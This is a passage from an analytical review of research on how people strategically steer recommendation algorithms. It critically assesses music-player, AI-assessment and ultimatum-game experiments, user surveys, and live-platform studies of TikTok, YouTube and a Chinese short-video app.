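The messages had no detectable effect on average listening time, but strategic listeners wouldn't necessarily change their average. If they think time counts, they should stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, which increases the spread of listening times. The spread grew among people told that time counted and shrank among people told that likes counted, but neither change was statistically significant after Cen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons (p = 0.06 for both).

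Cen and colleagues also found no interaction between the messages and the promise of recommendations. A message about what counts affected participants who expected no recommendations about as much as those who expected them. If people rate songs to get better ones later, the effect should be larger among those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants already believed likes were the best way to shape recommendations, so they used likes more when they expected recommendations, regardless of the message.

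The experiment was also too small to settle the question. Its 95% confidence interval is consistent with the message about likes multiplying ratings by a factor anywhere from a third smaller to 40% larger among people who expected recommendations than among those who did not.

### Experimenter demand

Participants sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Someone who reads that an algorithm will give more weight to likes may take this as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why demand can't be the main explanation.

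The promise of recommendations changed behaviour on every measure, even though it revealed nothing about how the algorithm worked. Each participant read only one description of the study, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. But even without knowing about the other group, participants could still feel that testing an algorithm called for more activity than a study of popular taste. Only one of the descriptions asked for feedback on the results, so the promise was not the only difference between them.

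Cen and colleagues also point to changes in behaviour that the instructions didn't mention. People told that listening time counted rated fewer songs. This is better evidence, because a participant who was just being obedient would have changed only how long they listened. Still, "more attention" to listening time suggests less attention to everything else, and an eager participant could infer this as easily as a strategic one. They also report that the message about likes significantly changed the spread of listening times, but this is one of the two results that lost significance after their own correction.

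Expecting recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older participants to make 1.3 more. Cen and colleagues think demand effects are unlikely to produce such a difference, because they assigned people to groups without regard to age. But younger and older people could still react differently to a hint about what the researchers want, even when random assignment makes the groups similar in age. Cen and colleagues also overstate the contrast when they describe older participants as doing the opposite of younger ones. Both age groups rated more songs when they expected recommendations, and the difference between their increases was not significant.

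*How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, Cen's summary for the website of the company that recruited the participants, is less cautious than the paper. It treats the changes in unmentioned behaviour as showing that demand did not cause the effects.

The missing interaction is a bigger problem for the strategic explanation than any of these points. People who expected no recommendations had nothing to gain from rating more songs, yet they apparently responded to the messages too. They may have wanted to give the researchers good data, or they may have carried over habits from Spotify.

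The motive makes little difference to the exogeneity assumption, because a like given to help a researcher still depends on what the participant believes about the algorithm as well as on the song. The motive matters much more for predicting behaviour on a real service, where there is no researcher to help. Experimenters could estimate the size of the problem by telling some participants which result they hoped for and measuring how much that alone changed their behaviour.

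### Changed signals and worse signals

The experiment shows that engagement signals change with participants' beliefs, but Cen and colleagues had no separate measure of which songs participants enjoyed, so they could not tell whether the signals became a worse guide to what people like.

Suppose a participant hears twelve songs and enjoys six. With no information about what counts, they press the like button for three of those six. After reading that likes count, they press it for six songs. They may have liked all six songs they enjoy, which would make the signal more accurate. Or they may have added likes for three songs they find dull because they want more from the same genre. Half their likes would then misrepresent their opinion of the song, though they might reflect their interest in the genre. Both cases add three likes, about the increase in the experiment, so the number of likes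 can't distinguish them. The published measure is even less informative because it adds likes and dislikes together.

In the free-text survey that followed, one participant admitted giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands, so at least some likes were meant to influence recommendations. But one answer can't show whether the data as a whole got better or worse.

The comparison group isn't a reliable baseline for how people behave when they aren't trying to steer their recommendations. Cen and colleagues asked its members to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora, where they may already have been doing so. This probably made the effects of the messages look smaller than they would among people without that habit.

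An experiment on accuracy would need a few more steps:

1. Several days before the main session, and without mentioning any algorithm, researchers would ask participants how much they enjoy a set of songs. Participants would later receive some of the songs they rated highly, so they would have a reason to be truthful.
2. Participants would then use the player, with some of the same songs mixed in, after reading different accounts of what it measures.
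3. For each account, the researchers would calculate what share of liked songs people really enjoyed and what share of the songs they enjoyed they also liked. If both shares fell, likes would have become less accurate.
4. To find out whether anyone was worse off, the researchers would train the same recommender on each group's data and ask participants to score its suggestions without knowing where they came from.

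According to an earlier draft of Cen and colleagues' paper, participants who had been promised recommendations received three and gave feedback on them, but the researchers didn't use this feedback in the analysis. The feedback could have roughly indicated whether the message about likes led to better suggestions.

In a later laboratory experiment, Schleef (2026) first measured people's preferences and then had them choose with the help of personalised recommendations. Participants chose better options when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased, and on average they were willing to pay for the unbiased one. The experiment tested how recommendations affect choices, not whether people distort their signals, but it shows that measuring preferences first is practical.

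### Presenting oneself to an AI

Research on hiring has tested more directly what people do when they guess at a machine's criteria. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI was assessing them, apparently because they expected it to value analysis.

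Unlike the music experiment, one study included participants who described how they approach tasks without any mention of assessment. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, they averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. If the unassessed descriptions are accurate, both kinds of assessment made people exaggerate how analytically they think, and the AI had the larger effect. But nobody tested how analytically the participants actually thought.

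A shift in the average doesn't necessarily change who is chosen. If every applicant added 0.4 to their score, an employer who ranked them would choose the same people. The ranking changes only if some applicants exaggerate more than others. The effect was stronger among younger people in a sample representative of the US population, which suggests that some do. Goergen and colleagues calculated that with a cut-off of 6 out of 7, 27% of participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them probably reached the cut-off by chance, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

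In later studies, participants ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the result could win them a place in a paid research pool. This gave them their own reason to impress the assessor, which makes experimenter demand a less likely explanation. To change what participants believed about the algorithm, two of these studies had some of them first write down why their expectations might be wrong. On a scale where lower scores mean a more analytical self-description, the median was 18 for people assessed by the algorithm, 20 for people assessed by a human, and 20 for people assessed by the algorithm after questioning their expectations.

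In a stronger version, researchers told participants that it was wrong to think an algorithm couldn't process emotions and intuition, and asked them for a reason why it might focus on these. Participants then presented themselves as more intuitive than people facing a human did. The instructions strongly hinted at the expected response, so participants may have responded partly to what they thought the researchers wanted. The two studies still support the view that beliefs about the assessor's criteria cause the effect, because the assessor was the same algorithm throughout.

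Goergen and colleagues also ran a field study. They advertised an event-planning job on Upwork, a freelancing website, in two versions that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. Among the 278 applicants, those who responded to the AI version averaged 4.41 on the analytical scale, and those who responded to the human version averaged 4.02. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

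### Training an AI at one's own expense

Applicants lose little by presenting themselves as analytical, but people often have to give something up to steer an algorithm. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game to study whether people would do this. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, neither player gets anything.

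In the first experiment, 213 participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. About half the participants read that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, than participants who knew nothing about any training (p = 0.01). The two groups did not differ on fair offers.

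Participants could have rejected unfair offers to get better ones later. The second experiment, which recruited 339 people, therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the comparison group, whose choices did not train an AI. The participants may have cared about fairness for its own sake. Treiman and colleagues also suggest that participants may have hoped others would do the same for them.

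Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, but the comparison group did not. Some of the effect may therefore come from feeling watched, which could make people stricter about fairness even if they weren't trying to teach the AI.

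*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern in five experiments, which may include the earlier two. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. The paper's new finding comes from a later session, in which participants learned that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not.

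A purely strategic person would have gone back to normal, because there was nothing left to teach the AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Choices made during training are a poor guide to the behaviour of people who have never trained an AI, but a better guide to what the same participants did later. They may also be a good guide to the offers people want an AI to make.

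If steering a feed is habit-forming too, a platform couldn't make its signals reflect users' tastes again just by announcing that it no longer used those signals. Listeners might keep skipping ballads long after skips stopped affecting their recommendations, whereas the strategic users in the formal models would stop at once.

### From the laboratory to the feed

These experiments support the assumption that people respond to their beliefs about what an algorithm measures, even when those beliefs come from a sentence of instructions. The direction of the response is less likely to carry over to social media feeds. Job applicants mostly want a favourable assessment, so they tend to exaggerate in the same direction. Some feed users may add likes while others withhold them, so the average number of likes might stay the same while individual likes become harder to interpret.

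The ultimatum game is closer to a feed in that people accept a small loss now to influence what an algorithm does later. Treiman and colleagues also left participants to guess how the AI would learn from their choices, as platforms mostly do with their users. But unfair offers provoke moral feelings that a mediocre song doesn't, so the willingness to train an AI for strangers may be most relevant when users engage on other people's behalf, as in the TikTok campaigns for marginalised authors.

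Most of these experiments made the information hard to miss, but in real life people often don't read it. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could choose whether to allow AI training and whether to read about how it would use their choices. Most agreed to the training without reading about it, and they behaved much like people who didn't know about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers.

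Treiman and colleagues conclude that information changes the data only if people engage with it. However, participants chose whether to read it, and people who care more about fairness may also be more curious about the training. If so, some of the difference between readers and non-readers would have existed anyway. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation led to about the same reading times and changes in behaviour as a brief one. If feeds work the same way, a help page about the algorithm would affect the small group who read it and give the platform a mix of two kinds of data.

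People can also form beliefs about how they are being assessed without being told. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based assessment. The company had not said who or what would judge them, but on a scale from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), their average guess was 4.7. Those who more strongly suspected an algorithm also reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more, with a correlation of 0.12. So users may still behave strategically when a platform doesn't disclose what it measures.

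No direct replication or field version of the music experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. Two papers from 2025 rely on self-reports instead. Fedorova and colleagues cite earlier large-scale experiments as showing that strategic behaviour is prominent, and add only a small survey of their own. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked 591 people whether they use ratings or faster scrolling to influence Netflix and TikTok.

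*WatchLens* (2026) describes a better tool for a follow-up, a video platform on which experimenters can change one part of the recommender at a time. In its first user study, people watched for longer when the page around each video suggested similar videos rather than a more varied selection. That study changed the algorithm, whereas Cen and colleagues changed only what people believed about it.

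A live service could vary both the weight on likes and what users know about it. It could increase the weight for half of its users, and truthfully tell half of each group how much likes count. Comparing informed and uninformed users under the same weight would show the effect of the information. But their feeds would begin to differ as soon as their behaviour did, so the cleanest comparison would come from the first few sessions.

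## What users say they do

Experiments show how people using an unfamiliar music player respond to a few sentences of instructions. Researchers have mostly studied what people do on their own TikTok or Spotify accounts by asking them.

### A survey of 100 TikTok users

Haupt and colleagues surveyed US TikTok users in December 2022 and January 2023 through a website that pays people for small online tasks. The survey, which they call large-scale, received only 118 responses, 100 of them complete enough to use. Even in a random sample of 100, a figure of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This sample wasn't random, and its members were older than TikTok users generally are.

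About 60% said they did something to influence their future feed. In all, 21% made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% used explicit feedback such as likes and follows. A few watched videos they didn't like to avoid signaling to TikTok that they disliked the whole category.

The question was which actions people take to curate their feed, which assumes that they take some. They had already been asked to explain why TikTok showed them certain content, partly to get them thinking about the algorithm. Even so, about 40% reported no attempt to influence their feed.

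Another question asked what participants would do differently in a private mode, in which TikTok didn't record what they watched:

| Answer | Participants |
|---|---|
| No change, no reason given | 45 |
| No change, because the feed would be less personalised | 14 |
| Watch things they avoid being associated with, such as embarrassing videos | 10 |
| Watch things they don't want clogging their feed | 9 |
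| Explore new topics more | 9 |
| Other | 8 |

Nearly 30% therefore say they would watch different things if TikTok weren't recording. This is better evidence of distorted viewing than the 60% figure, because it compares what people watch now with what they say they would watch unobserved. But only the nine people worried about a clogged feed clearly resemble the listener who skips a ballad they enjoy. Those who would watch embarrassing videos may care more about privacy than about recommendations.

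Fifty-nine people said they would change nothing, although about 60 try to influence their feed. This may be because much of that effort consists of liking and following, which doesn't require watching anything different. Some participants may also have given the hypothetical question little thought.

### The question after the music experiment

Cen and colleagues asked the participants in their music experiment whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. The question gave an example of each: giving a song a thumbs-up to get similar songs, and not clicking on an advertisement for fear of seeing more like it.

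Participants answered in their own words, and ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions. An answer counted as strategic if it showed that the person anticipated how their actions would affect recommendations and changed their behaviour as a result. On average, ChatGPT classified 47% of answers as strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear.

The first figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Since the answers were the same in every session, the variation came from the coding. ChatGPT would have coded 28% of answers as strategic in a session one standard deviation below the average, and 66% in a session one standard deviation above it. Averaging ten sessions reduces random variation, but it can't correct any general tendency ChatGPT has to code ambiguous answers as strategic. Cen and colleagues read the answers themselves to identify themes, but the percentages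 come from ChatGPT alone.

### Later surveys

In the 2025 survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 68 of 100 American adults said they had intentionally interacted with something to get more of it in their feed, and 62 had avoided interacting with something to get less of it. Respondents said whether they had ever done these things, so someone who did them once counts the same as someone who does them every day.

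*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports that 53% of 234 TikTok users and 54% of 392 Netflix users rate content to get more or less like it. Many of these ratings are probably accurate, since people who give a film a thumbs-up to get similar films usually like it. When asked how they react to content they don't want to see again, 51% of TikTok users and 31% of Netflix users said they scroll past it faster than they otherwise would or change how they interact with other content.

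The researchers put the same questions to "digital twins", language models that use a participant's earlier survey responses to answer as that person. Of the Netflix twins, 99.5% said they used ratings to influence recommendations, compared with 54% of the people they represented. A company that surveyed simulated users would have greatly overestimated how many of its customers do this.

Wording can change answers a lot, even within one survey. In 2026, the consultancy MTM surveyed 2,000 regular social media users in Britain and the United States. According to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*, 88% had engaged in "training" behaviours, such as watching something for longer, searching for a topic to influence recommendations or keeping several accounts. But only 70% of Generation Z, 64% of millennials and 47% of older users said they direct the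 algorithm. The survey left out occasional users, and MTM belongs to a marketing company.

No nationally representative survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how many people do these things. In a representative survey in Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), 36% of people felt in control of their algorithm and 40% said they didn't understand algorithms, but these figures describe attitudes rather than behavior.

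An older Pew Research Center survey of American adults, *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works*, did ask about behaviour. Fortune (2018) reported that 14% of Facebook users thought ordinary users had a lot of control over their feed, 57% a little and 28% none. According to MediaPost, 50%, 40% and 24% of these groups, respectively, had tried to influence their own feed. These figures imply that about 37% of users had tried. That is lower than most of the later figures, but Facebook in 2018 relied much more on friends' posts than TikTok does, so the difference doesn't show that the behaviour has become more common.

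### Helping, hiding and confusing

People who try to help a recommender often exaggerate, like the participant in the music experiment who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated. Such a rating is useful for learning which genres the listener wants, but misleading for predicting whether similar listeners would enjoy the song. Another participant leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more of its genre, so their listening time reflects what they want to hear next rather than what they have enjoyed.

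Other attempts to help involve no exaggeration. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 people, mostly young users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. To influence their feeds, 20 ignored or swiped past posts, 19 searched for new topics and 14 clicked on posts. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", because people deliberately use actions that platforms treat as passive behaviour. Someone who swipes past a boring video to discourage similar ones does what a naive user would do, so the signal is still accurate. Searches are harder to interpret, because the platform may record the same search from someone who wants information and someone who wants to break up a repetitive feed.

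Hiding can leave gaps or false signals. Private browsing leaves a person's main account accurate but incomplete, and the missing topics are likely to be the ones they find embarrassing or don't want repeated. The ballad listener's skip is a false signal if the service counts it as dislike.

Users can also make a signal more accurate by hiding activity that doesn't reflect their own taste. One participant in Cen and colleagues' study keeps several YouTube accounts so that links from friends won't affect their recommendations. Another tries not to let friends search for music on their phone.

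A few people try to confuse the system. One participant clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike, clicks "dislike" on ones they enjoy, and sometimes leaves the room while a video plays. They want to be "purposefully unpredictable" so that YouTube won't pigeonhole them, and they use their subscriptions to find what they want to watch. YouTube couldn't correct for this by reversing their ratings, because some may be sincere. But if it responded to the contradictory signals with a more varied feed, this user would be satisfied, even though YouTube had misjudged their opinion of many videos.

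### Folk theories

People choose these tactics based on folk theories, or informal beliefs about how a feed works. Eslami and colleagues studied such theories among Facebook users in 2016, and Simpson, Hamann and Semaan studied LGBTQ+ TikTok users several years later.

Haupt and colleagues tested which kinds of content people think an algorithm treats as related. They asked participants to imagine wanting more sports videos and to choose one of three unrelated videos to engage with. Most chose a beard-cutting tutorial over a makeup tutorial or a song performed in a historic venue. When the goal was to see less makeup content, most chose an analysis of American football over a dog-training video or a clip from a romantic comedy. More than half explained their choices in terms of gender.

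These participants apparently expected TikTok to identify what kind of person they are and recommend what similar people watch. Users in Haupt and colleagues' formal model reason similarly when they avoid content that might place them in the wrong group. Like the model's rumour about mainstream videos, the participants' theory could come true if enough sports fans watched beard tutorials.

One of Li and colleagues' interviewees thought that the platform responds to "Not interested" by showing slightly less of the unwanted content and waiting to see whether the user notices, so she concluded that she had to keep repeating the signal. If many people believed this, the number of "Not interested" signals about a topic would partly measure users' persistence rather than how much they dislike the topic.

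### When the theory is wrong

Some mistaken beliefs have no effect on the data. One person in Haupt and colleagues' survey and one in Li and colleagues' interviews reported trying to influence their feed by talking about topics near their phone. If the apps don't listen, this wastes a little effort but leaves the engagement signals unchanged.

People can also be right that an action matters but wrong about its effect. One interviewee searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another repeatedly searched for the anime *Haikyuu!!* when she was interested in it, then moved on to a different series. The platform kept recommending *Haikyuu!!* even after she searched for the new one.

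Users' beliefs about how their feedback affects strangers also influence what they do. One interviewee swiped past posts she disliked instead of pressing "Not interested" because she thought that posts many people marked this way might not reach those who needed them. Her platform therefore received a weaker signal of dislike, even though she had a clear opinion and an easy way to express it.

People who think they have no influence over their feed may not try to change it. This could explain why only 24% of the Facebook users who felt powerless had tried, although some of those who tried may have felt powerless because they failed. Other users may be too optimistic, since Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports that TikTok users have less control over their feeds than they think.

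### Why self-reports can be too high or too low

Self-reports can exaggerate strategic behaviour. Questions that give examples of a tactic make it easier to remember or imagine using it. People may also describe an ordinary reaction as a strategy once a researcher asks about strategies. For example, someone who scrolls past a dull advertisement may truthfully say that this teaches the algorithm something, even if they would have scrolled just as fast without that thought. People who answer paid online surveys may also think about algorithms more than most users do.

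Self-reports can also miss strategic behaviour that has become a habit. After the music experiment, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. But those who said they hadn't changed also responded to the instructions. Compared with people in that group who were told nothing about what counted, those told that likes counted gave about 2.1 more likes and dislikes, and those told that listening time counted gave about 3.4 fewer. Cen and colleagues suggest that users may behave strategically without realising it.

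This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because it sorts people by an answer they gave afterwards, which may depend on what they had read. Someone who tried to influence the algorithm in both sessions could truthfully say that their behaviour hadn't changed. Some people also reported a change even though they had read nothing about recommendations or what counted. They may have become used to the player.

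Even an accurate count of strategic users wouldn't show how much of a platform's data they affect. A person who withholds one like a month and a person who plans every swipe would both answer yes when asked whether they act strategically. Researchers could learn more by picking a few of each person's recent likes and skips and asking the reason for each while the person still remembers it.

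## What live platforms show

Surveys can show which tactics people say they use on their feeds, but not how a recommender responds to those tactics. Some researchers have studied a recommender's responses on live platforms, either by tracking its recommendations after users change their behaviour or by sending it chosen signals from test accounts.

### A campaign to send people to bed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that late-night use went up when one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night scrolling in spring 2022. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, reminding viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

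Like X, the platform ranks videos by a score that combines predictions of several actions, such as watching, liking and sharing. From 29 April to 6 May, it applied a different rule to a random 10% of its registered users. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a constant b to the score of every reminder clip:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The boost ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so it added at most one clip per person on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the boosted users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control users.

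The table shows how much more time the boosted group spent than the control group:

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the app, 1–5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| On the app, all day | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear change |
| Watching live streams | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper's headline figures for the campaign week, 14.75% at night and 2.18% overall, come from daily rather than weekly records. The lasting increase at night is well established, but the increase in total use after the campaign is less certain because it is statistically significant at the 5% level only in weeks three to five.

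Most people in the boosted group never saw a reminder. For those who saw one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that the short clip raised night use by 93% during the campaign week.

### What the recommender learned

Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated how much some users like celebrity entertainment. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data that could correct the mistake. In their model, new data changes the platform's estimate of the ideal share of such content by

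ω × (true share − current estimate)

where ω (omega) is the weight the platform gives the new data. Because retraining has costs, the platform changes its recommendations only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold.

Suppose a platform estimates that a user wants 5% celebrity content when the user would prefer 15%, and that the threshold for changing the feed is 3 percentage points. If ordinary viewing has a weight of 0.1, the estimate moves by 1 point and the feed stays the same. If responses to the campaign have a weight of 0.5, the estimate moves by 5 points, and the feed changes and stays changed after the campaign ends.

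The mix of recommended videos supports this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the boosted group than in the control group. Anime's share was 2.5% larger, and books' share was 2.4% smaller. The largest gains were in categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the campaign.

The boosted group also watched a larger fraction of what the platform recommended in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence against the rival explanation that the clips simply advertised celebrity content, because advertising should have increased interest mainly in related categories.

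The researchers could see only the feeds, not the platform's estimates of users' tastes. Celebrity entertainment gained just 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games, which is odd if the platform had mainly detected a taste for celebrities. The platform's scores also depend on the time of day. If people who stay up late tend to get more games and anime, the mix could have changed simply because the boosted group was using the app later at night.

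Luo and colleagues also expected the biggest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the platform had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

### Did the platform misread its users?

The campaign changed what users did, and they could respond to it without any belief about the recommender. The experiment therefore tests only the platform's half of the problem, which is whether a recommender carries behaviour from unusual circumstances into later recommendations. The recommender probably does this, if Luo and colleagues are right about the mechanism.

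Luo and colleagues interpret the update as better matching, not as a mistake. People watched more of what the platform offered them, so its predictions of engagement may have improved. But the campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, and a score built from viewing, likes and shares doesn't penalize lost sleep. They did not measure sleep or well-being, so nobody knows whether users ended up worse off. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use fell by about 2%, although this result was only marginally significant.

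The experiment also suggests that if a recommender has stopped showing something people like, it can correct this by showing the item again and measuring how they respond. This works less well with strategic users, since the ballad listener would skip a promoted ballad too.

### Skipping and "Not interested" on TikTok

The July 2026 news reports about TikTok users' limited control over their feeds were based on an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, who ran automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Each run had three phases:

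1. A new account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. The researchers copied this viewing history to four new accounts by replaying the data that the app had sent to TikTok. For the next 200 videos, two of the copies skipped everything. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not interested".
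3. For another 200 videos, one account of each kind carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

Copying the history let the researchers compare different responses from accounts with the same past. They ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

TikTok personalised the feeds quickly. In the first phase, 38% to 45% of the videos were on the chosen topic, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything from the start.

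Before the main runs, Kaplan and colleagues carried out a smaller test with copies of a cooking account:

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no personalisation. In the main experiment, "Not interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten of the fifteen runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five. These accounts watched the video before pressing the button, and TikTok treats watching as a sign of interest, so the button may work even better for people who press it at once.

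So users who skip videos to get fewer like them are right that it can work. But the experiment used automated accounts, which have no tastes or beliefs, so it can't show how many people do this or how often they skip something they would have enjoyed.

The accounts also behaved more consistently than people do. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) analysed data from real TikTok users and found that scrolling past a video faster seemed to have relatively little effect on later recommendations. The two results are compatible if TikTok responds to a long run of skips on one topic but hardly responds to an occasional quick scroll past a post.

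### What "relapse" means

Kaplan and colleagues say that a feed relapsed if the account that went back to watching a topic received significantly more of it than the account that kept rejecting it. The table shows how many of the five runs relapsed:

| Earlier response | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| "Not interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The experiment doesn't show that the feedback wears off unless users keep repeating it, although Ars Technica reports that it does. The accounts where the topic came back had started watching it again. A person who rejects cooking videos in March and watches them in April may well want them back.

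Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, said in Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) that a button that doesn't work as advertised would violate the EU's Digital Services Act. TikTok had not commented when the article appeared. The relapses are weak evidence that the button doesn't work as advertised, because the accounts had given TikTok a new reason to show the topic.

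To find out whether feedback wears off by itself, researchers would need to stop pressing the button on an account without watching or skipping anything. Kaplan and colleagues could do this with the method they used to check that their copied accounts worked, which was to request the next 200 videos from TikTok without sending back any viewing data. Repeating such requests over several weeks would show whether a rejected topic returned.

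The relapses matter most to people trying to break a habit. Someone who has rejected betting videos for weeks and then watches a few in a weak moment may not want more, but their record looks the same as that of someone who has changed their mind.

### YouTube's buttons

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), an earlier study, tested feedback from real users. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers to install a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or nothing, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group (Mozilla, *Quantitative study*).

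Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 volunteers rejected about 30,000 videos. Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it was similar to a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of videos for similarity, and a statistical model judged the rest. Mozilla reported these results:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
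| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for "Not interested". Their automated accounts watched videos on a topic until YouTube recommended more of it, then repeatedly used one kind of feedback. Pressing "Not interested" on the homepage removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations there, on average.

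Persistence probably explains much of the difference. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each and could keep watching similar ones. Mozilla acknowledged that such viewing might justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad, and that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. Mozilla also counted sidebar recommendations, not just those on the homepage.

In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. These users can steer their recommendations only through ordinary behaviour, such as skipping, which is harder for the platform to interpret.

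Other users avoid leaving a record. Engadget reported that some of Mozilla's participants watched videos while logged out or through a VPN to prevent unwanted recommendations. These users were anticipating measurement on a live platform, and most of this behavior would be missing from their account records.

### From clicks to watch time

These tests examine how a recommender responds to users while its basic goal stays the same. In 2011 and 2012, YouTube changed its recommender's goal from maximising clicks to maximising watch time.

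Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, draw on YouTube's public statements and later research for two explanations of its switch from clicks to watch time. One is that clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, whereas watch time better indicated that people found a video worth watching. The other is that longer sessions give YouTube more chances to show ads. Both can be true, and Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time is a better measure of satisfaction.

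Creators make misleading thumbnails, and they had a reason to change their videos once watch time counted. Viewers could have adapted too. When clicks counted, someone who wanted fewer celebrity rumours had a reason not to click on one, even out of curiosity. When watch time counted instead, they could click and leave after a few seconds. They could also leave a good documentary running while they cooked, to get more documentaries.

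Viewers would have done these things only if they knew or suspected what YouTube measured. Neither explanation for the switch depends on whether they did. YouTube doesn't seem to have published evidence either way, and no other platform seems to have published evidence of viewers adapting to a new metric.

Total watch time couldn't show whether viewers were acting strategically. If the average time people watched each video rose from three minutes before the switch to four afterwards, YouTube may have recommended longer videos, creators may have made longer ones, or viewers may have stayed longer to influence their feeds.

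YouTube could have separated these causes by showing videos uploaded before the switch to randomly chosen viewers, both before and after it. Creators would not have changed those videos in response to the new metric, and the recommender would not have chosen the audience. If viewing times still rose, viewers must have changed, although their tastes could have changed for unrelated reasons. Unchanged viewing times would also be hard to interpret, since perhaps few viewers had heard about the switch.

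### Why logs rarely reveal anticipation

To identify anticipation, researchers have to show that a user would have responded differently to the same item if they had believed something different about the algorithm. Platform logs don't record beliefs, and an update that changes what users believe about the algorithm usually also changes the items they see.

Suppose listeners skip 30% of ballads before a music service updates its recommender and 40% afterwards. The new recommender may choose worse ballads or play them to people who like them less, or listeners may be skipping ballads so that they get fewer of them. If the service also plays a few randomly chosen ballads to everyone, it can check whether listeners now skip those more often too. If they do, poor recommendations can't be the only cause. But listeners could still be skipping more out of boredom, if the update also led the service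 to play more ballads.

To distinguish steering from boredom, the service could tell a random group of listeners how it uses skips, leave the algorithm unchanged, and compare their responses to the random ballads with everyone else's.

Outside researchers usually can't run such a test, and the data they get often fit several motives. The University of Washington researchers found that TikTok users finished fewer videos from accounts they followed but engaged with them more. They guessed that people engage with a friend's video to show support, even if they don't want to watch it. The same pattern would appear if people liked their friends' videos to keep them in the feed.

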